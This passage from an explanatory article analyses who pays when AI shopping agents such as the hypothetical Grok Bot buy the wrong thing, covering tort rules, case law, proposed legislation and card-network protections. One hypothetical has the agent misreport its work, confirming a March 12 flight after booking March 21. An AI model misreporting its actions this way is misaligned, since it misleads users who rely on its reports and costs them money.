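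Even then, he would face the economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims for purely financial losses. If Grok Bot ordered the wrong medicine and it made him ill, he could seek compensation for the illness. The rule could limit a claim for a wasted $600, because that loss involves no injury or property damage.

Courts have two main reasons for the rule. First, a careless act can cost many people money. A driver who blocks a tunnel may make thousands of people late for work, and judges do not want to make him pay for every lost hour. Second, when two parties have a contract, judges generally prefer to let its terms determine who bears a financial risk.

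The second reason is a serious problem in Texas. In *Southwestern Bell v. DeLanney* (1991), a phone company left a customer's ad out of the Yellow Pages, and he sued for negligence over his lost profits. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that he could sue only for breach of contract, because the company's duty to publish the ad came from the contract and he had lost only what the contract promised. SpaceXSI could likewise argue that its duty to book flights correctly comes only from its agreement with the user.

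A cardholder whose card is leaked has a somewhat better case, because a duty to protect personal data can exist independently of a contract. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue their employer for purely financial losses after hackers stole their data. Other states' courts are divided on this.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Careless false statements are an important exception to the rule, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after traveling. The correct policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this. The airline refused his claim, so he took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

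Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

In *Moffatt*, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about the airline's fares. Grok Bot instead acts for the buyer, and the airline that sells him a ticket has told him nothing false, so *Moffatt* gives him no claim against the airline.

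A user could have a stronger case against SpaceXSI if Grok Bot misreported what it had done. Suppose it booked a flight for March 21 but told the user, "Your March 12 flight is confirmed." If he relied on that message and missed the 24-hour cancellation window, the false report cost him $600. Texas recognizes claims for careless misstatements too, but its courts may require a loss separate from what the contract promised. SpaceXSI could also argue that he should have read the airline's confirmation email.

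### Warranty and product liability

A warranty claim avoids the economic loss rule, because warranties exist partly to compensate people for products that fail to do what the seller promised. But the implied warranty that a product will work properly applies to goods, and a monthly subscription to a cloud agent is probably a service. Texas courts have recognized an implied warranty for services, but mainly for repairs to existing property. SpaceXSI also provides its service "as is", which normally excludes implied warranties. The user would therefore have to rely on a specific promise, such as Musk's.

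The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might refuse to enforce, as unconscionable, a disclaimer that makes users responsible for everything. That would remove one of SpaceXSI's defenses, but the user would still need a valid claim.

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. US courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed, but that case concerned a teenager's death. A user who lost only the price of a ticket would face the economic loss rule again.

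The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and makes defects easier to prove, but it does not help with mistaken purchases. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Grok Bot launched in August, so its provider might argue that it launched too early to be covered, although a major update could bring it within the directive.

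The directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally, but not for purely financial loss. Someone might have a claim if Grok Bot deleted their family photographs while cleaning up files, but not if it bought them the wrong ticket. The European Commission had also proposed a law to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

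### California's ban on one defense

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would probably fail in California for this reason alone.

AB 316 creates no new right to compensation. The user still has to prove negligence or another recognized claim, and the company can still argue that it did not cause the loss or that the user was partly to blame. It is also unclear how much AB 316 would help a Californian whose contract with SpaceXSI calls for Texas law.

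The ban covers people who use AI as well as those who build it. If a shop sued a customer for refusing to pay, he might be unable to argue that his bot had acted alone.

### When Grok Bot runs another company's model

A week before the October promise, Musk announced that Grok Bot's available models would include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but he did not explain which tasks would go to which model (Constantin, 2026, *Musk’s Grok Bot will use Anthropic’s Claude, Midjourney and Suno models*). If Grok Bot books a ticket for the wrong date, the user may therefore not know which company's model made the error.

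Finding the cause could be difficult even with the company's records. The outside model may have misread the calendar, or SpaceXSI's software may have sent it an old picture of the page or clicked in the wrong place after the model picked the right date. SpaceXSI and the model's maker would each have reason to blame the other.

The user would normally do better to claim against SpaceXSI, because he pays it and has a contract with it. He usually has no contract with the model's maker for his use of Grok Bot, so he could not sue it for breach of contract, and the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to a negligence claim. Agent Liability, a website about claims over AI agents, similarly puts the company that deploys an agent first in line to pay. That company may then recover money from the model's maker if their contract allows it. Musk's promise to cover Grok Bot's mistakes also makes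 no exception for those that began in someone else's model.

The June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would forbid a shopping agent to pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's express and specific permission. If the user gave permission, the other system would have the same duties to the user as the first. Grok Bot's automatic choice of models might break such a rule if using an outside model counts as passing on authority.

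### Should the user, the provider or the merchant pay?

The argument for leaving the loss with the user is that he chose to use an agent and benefits from it. The UK law firm Cripps, in *Artificial acceptance*, adds that merchants should not carry the risk because they cannot tell whether a customer is using AI. SpaceXSI and Target also leave the loss with the user in their terms, as does Visa in its rules for agents in its own program.

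SpaceXSI also took this position in court in July 2026, when, under its old name xAI, it sued a man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. In other cases, claimants argue that the company itself is responsible for what users make with Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

Cripps' argument is a good reason to protect the merchant, but not a reason to make the user pay instead of the agent's provider. The user can't inspect the model or correct its faults, while the provider can fix an error once for every customer.

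The provider can also spread the cost across its users. At the invented rate used earlier, one user in 10,000 has a bad purchase each week. If each bad purchase costs $600 and there are 800,000 users, the total is $48,000 a week, or 6 cents per user. The main objection is that users would have less reason to write clear instructions or check their orders. A provider that had to pay for every regretted purchase might also make the agent ask for approval so often that it no longer saved users any time.

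Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, 2026, would move some responsibility to providers. Under the June draft, an agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Companies could not remove these duties through their terms. Providers would have to take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, and the Federal Trade Commission could penalize violations.

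But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the bill does not determine who pays for a mistaken order or when an agent can bind its user. A fine paid to the government would not reimburse the user. The bill was before a Senate committee when the firm wrote.

Some proposals could make merchants pay for agents' mistakes, though few people argue that merchants should do so in general. Under the Center for Data Innovation's proposal on payment errors, the bank would normally pay first and might then recover the money from the merchant. CBA, a trade group for consumer banks, says the 1978 law on electronic payments gave people the confidence to use such payments by clearly limiting their liability. A similar limit might encourage people to use agents, but it wouldn't settle which company pays.

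Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* predicts that, even under the present rules, merchants will face more chargebacks they cannot easily contest, and that some will block agents as a result. If the law made an honest shop refund every agent's error, more shops would have a reason to block agents.

The European Commission's November proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, also leaves the choice among the three open. Chargeflow reports that it would preserve consumers' rights even if they let an agent buy without confirmation, and that an agent's provider would have to disclose any payment from a seller and get the user's confirmation. The contract's validity would still depend on national law.

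A fairer rule might divide losses by cause. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should generally bear its cost. Under that rule, the user might bear the loss from a vague request such as "next Friday", because they could have given a date. The provider would bear it if the agent got a clear request wrong, and the merchant would if the checkout page was misleading.

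Applying such a rule requires knowing what the user asked for and what the agent did. Fortune (2026) describes a system in which the provider keeps the original request, turns it into precise limits, and has the user approve them before the agent starts. An investigator could then compare the limits with the user's words. Warner's draft would require agents to keep real-time records and give them to the user on request, so the traveler could check whether he or Grok Bot had chosen March 21.

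## What do card networks and other AI companies offer for agent purchases?

American Express has published a plan to cover some purchase mistakes by AI agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* calls American Express the only credit card provider that protects customers this way. Visa and Mastercard have focused on preventing mistakes. OpenAI and Meta reportedly hold users responsible for what their agents do, much as SpaceXSI does.

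### How a card network identifies an agent

When Grok Bot types a card number into an airline's website, the card issuer sees a $600 charge but not the request that led to it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes how a bank may know what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. The card networks are trying to give banks that missing information.

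American Express set out its system in April 2026, when it announced a developer kit for companies that build shopping agents. For a $600 plane ticket, the system would work roughly like this:

1. The company that makes the agent registers it with American Express, which verifies it.
2. The cardholder links his card to the agent.
3. He asks for a flight on March 12 and approves a record of the request, which American Express calls his purchase intent.
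4. American Express gives the agent a token, a stand-in card number, and the agent uses it to pay the airline.
5. American Express may also receive details of the shopping cart, before or after the payment, and can compare them with the request.

The cart details matter most when an agent buys a ticket for the wrong date. A $600 airline charge fits the request whether the flight leaves on March 12 or March 21, so American Express could catch the error only if the details included the date. In April, American Express was still developing the specifications for cart details and for registering agents. On October 15, the day of Musk's promise, Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reported that the company was working on a framework to check each purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before the agent pays.

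Visa announced in June that it had connected its network to ChatGPT, which could let an agent buy from any merchant that accepts Visa. Its controls include spending limits, required approvals and approved merchants (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*). Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a customer who asks for wireless headphones under $150. A spending limit would stop the agent from buying a $200 pair, but not a $140 pair with a cord.

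Forestell expects customers to approve most purchases themselves at first. He suggested that after a thousand approvals, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" Customers who say yes lose their last chance to notice a wrong date before paying.

Mastercard's program is called Agent Pay. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, wants the company to know which agent is making a purchase, who permitted it and what the agent may buy, according to *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* (Umoh). *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reported that in September both networks were still developing ways for agents to buy things, and many consumers remained wary of giving agents the final say.

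### Who pays for a wrong purchase under Visa's and Mastercard's programs?

Visa plans to settle disputes over agents' purchases by asking whether the customer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the order correctly, essentially the same questions it asks about any other purchase. In the case of the wrong-date ticket, the customer did want to buy a flight from the airline, and the airline did everything right. Forestell acknowledged to Ortutay and Sweet that there could be cases where both sides acted properly but "something happened in the middle". He said Visa was changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent this.

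This would reduce mistakes, but it would not compensate customers for those that still happened. Visa has since reportedly adopted the October rules that make cardholders responsible for what agents in its program do. Under those rules, the traveler would have to pay for the March 21 flight.

Mastercard's position is less clear. Umoh raised nearly the same case, in which an agent stays within its budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date, and asked who would be responsible. McLaughlin answered that people should be able to refuse if an agent "goes rogue and tries to do something". That helps if the agent asks first and the customer spots the mistake. McLaughlin is not reported to have said who pays if the customer misses it.

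### American Express's protection against agent errors

Amex Agent Purchase Protection, a plan from American Express, would cover purchases that differ from the customer's approved request. Its summary terms require the customer to use an eligible US credit card and to have tried to return the purchase. The agent must be registered, use the developer kit, and have sent American Express the approved request.

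American Express's summary terms contain no cap. The company can reject a claim if it cannot verify what the customer wanted or if the claim is fraudulent. Customers would also keep their usual right to dispute charges. The company can change the terms at any time and can suspend or limit purchases by agents.

The traveler with the wrong-date ticket would have a strong claim with American Express if his approved request said March 12. He would get back the $600 he paid, leaving $250 of his $850 loss. American Express might also pay the extra $100 for his replacement seat, but it is less likely to cover the $150 hotel night. The owner of the ugly fruit bowl would get nothing, because he asked for "something nice".

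It is unclear whether American Express's protection has started. In the spring, the company said it would apply "in the future", but on November 12 Kiplinger wrote as if customers already had it. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that when American Express extended its first service based on the developer kit to more customers in early December, it mentioned only the benefits and protections that already come with its cards. It is safer to ask American Express before relying on the new protection.

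Even if American Express's protection is now available, it would probably not cover someone who sends Grok Bot a photo of an American Express card. The agent would be using the real card number instead of a token, and American Express would have no approved request to compare with the purchase. American Express does not list SpaceX as a supporter of its program, and Grok Bot is not known to be a registered agent. It does list Stripe, so Grok Bot might one day qualify through Stripe's Link, but using Link does not by itself make an agent eligible.

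### Banks that refuse the agent

Musk's advice to send a photo of their card won't work for some customers, because their bank blocks the payment. JPMorgan Chase stops AI agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have given the agent the card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

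Stripe's single-use cards work, so a Chase customer may be able to use Grok Bot by paying through Link. Merchants complain that these cards count as commercial cards, which cost more to accept. The customer does not pay that cost directly, but it gives merchants another reason to turn agents away.

A blocked payment prevents a wrong purchase, but it can also stop a correct one and cause a loss if the fare rises while the user looks for another card. The October promise may not cover that loss because Grok Bot bought nothing, as when an agent stalls at the checkout. SpaceX could also blame the bank for the delay.

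### ChatGPT Wallet

On November 13, four weeks after Musk's promise, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works with dots, OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as the first wallet that both hides the real card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. Link also hides the card number, but its users can approve a budget instead of each purchase.

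With ChatGPT Wallet, the customer adds a card once. Before each purchase, the customer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiration date, and the charge goes to the real card (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number, so a leak from either would not expose it.

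*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each approval also creates a record of what the customer allowed the agent to buy. The record would be good evidence of an error if he approved a ticket for March 12 and the agent bought one for March 21. But if the approval screen showed March 21 and he didn't notice, the record would show that he agreed to the wrong date.

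This could also limit how much American Express's protection helps ChatGPT Wallet users. The protection applies when a purchase differs from the request the customer approved. If American Express treats his approval of the final cart as the request, the March 21 ticket would match it, even though he originally asked for March 12. He would have a better claim if the company also kept his original request. The protection would be most useful for purchases that an agent makes later without asking again, which ChatGPT Wallet does not yet allow. OpenAI expects that customers will eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and let the agent buy within them.

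Customers who pay through the wallet keep their card rewards and can still dispute a charge on the usual grounds, such as a faulty item, Constantin reported. OpenAI is not known to have promised refunds for its agents' mistakes. The wallet was first available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who were at least 18 and had eligible US cards. Some Plus subscribers with American Express cards gained access in December.

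### Do OpenAI and Meta hold users responsible?

On the day Musk made his promise, RedUSERS reported that SpaceX, Meta and OpenAI all make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf. SpaceX's subsidiary does so in its written terms.

OpenAI also appears to hold users responsible for what their agents buy. ConductAtlas summarizes terms that require people who use dots, OpenAI's agents, to give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, monitor the agents and accept liability for the agents' transactions. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that the site tracked this change on September 30. Because instructions must be clear, OpenAI could blame a user who asked for a ticket for "next Friday" and got one for the wrong date.

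RedUSERS' one-sentence account of Meta's terms is weaker evidence than the terms themselves would be. The outlet also reported that Meta's agent, Muse, asks the user to confirm each transaction by default, but that the user can give it standing permission. Grok Bot's default is looser, because it may buy without asking unless the user adds a rule.

SpaceXSI's written terms therefore look ordinary for the industry, but Musk's promise is unusual. PYMNTS reported, however, that an enforcement attorney from New York said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney's opinion doesn't give customers a new right to a refund.

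### Link and PayPal

Link limits each payment but does little to stop a wrong choice within the approved amount. When Stripe launched the service, Hill did not mention any refund for an agent's mistakes.

PayPal agreed to bring its wallet to ChatGPT in 2026, along with its buyer protection and help with disputes, according to Capital Brief. Part of the plan involved Instant Checkout, a shopping feature that OpenAI retired in March because it was prone to errors and few merchants wanted to pay the 4% fee.

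PayPal's buyer protection normally covers goods that never arrive or that differ significantly from the seller's description. If the buyer had paid with PayPal, PayPal could refund the headphones from the fake store. It would not normally refund the wrong-date ticket, because the airline sold the flight it described.

Customers can also limit their losses by giving an agent less money. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag, advised Kiplinger's readers to set up a separate checking account with a small balance for the agent. If the account held $300 and did not allow overdrafts, Grok Bot could not buy a $600 ticket with it. But a debit card gives weaker rights than a credit card when a shop never delivers, so this method protects better against expensive mistakes than against fake stores.

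### How the offers compare with Musk's promise

The table compares Musk's promise with American Express's planned protection and with the arrangements for Visa and ChatGPT Wallet, which do not cover the agent's mistakes. The leaked-card entries for those two refer to the ordinary protection against unauthorized use.

| Offer | Agent's mistakes | Leaked cards | Cap | Main conditions | How to claim |
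|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's promise, on behalf of SpaceX | Mistakes with a purchase | Yes, if Grok Bot leaks the card | None stated | None stated | No known procedure |
| American Express's planned protection | Purchases that differ from the approved request | No, but ordinary fraud protection applies | None stated | Eligible US credit card, registered agent, approved request, return started where possible | Through American Express, which has yet to publish full terms |
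| Visa's program for agents | No, the cardholder is responsible | Yes | None | Care with the card and prompt notice | Through the card issuer |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet | No, the user is responsible | Yes | Depends on the card | Eligible US card and approval of each purchase | Through the card issuer |

American Express's protection covers less than Musk's promise, but it would be worth more to a customer whose registered agent makes a clear mistake. American Express would already have the customer's request and could credit his card account. A Grok Bot user has to persuade SpaceX that Musk's reply on X covers his loss, and if SpaceX refuses, he may have to sue in Texas over a few hundred dollars.

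Suppose American Express pays 90% of valid claims for a $600 ticket, a rate invented for illustration. A valid claim is then worth $540 on average. Musk's promise covers the traveler's full $850 loss, so SpaceX would have to pay about 64% of such claims for the promise to be worth as much. SpaceX is not known to have paid any claims, so there is little reason to assume a rate that high.

American Express's narrow guarantee is worth nothing to a Grok Bot user who pays with a Visa debit card or to the customer in São Paulo, because neither meets its conditions. Even a small chance that SpaceX will pay is worth more to them.

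The promise also covers some losses that American Express's plan does not. If a thief copies a debit card number from Grok Bot's cloud computer and the bank refunds only $1,500 of a $2,000 theft, the user could ask SpaceX for the other $500. Musk's wording also doesn't exclude requests that are too subjective for American Express to verify, such as one for the "best" flight, though SpaceX could also object that they are too subjective.
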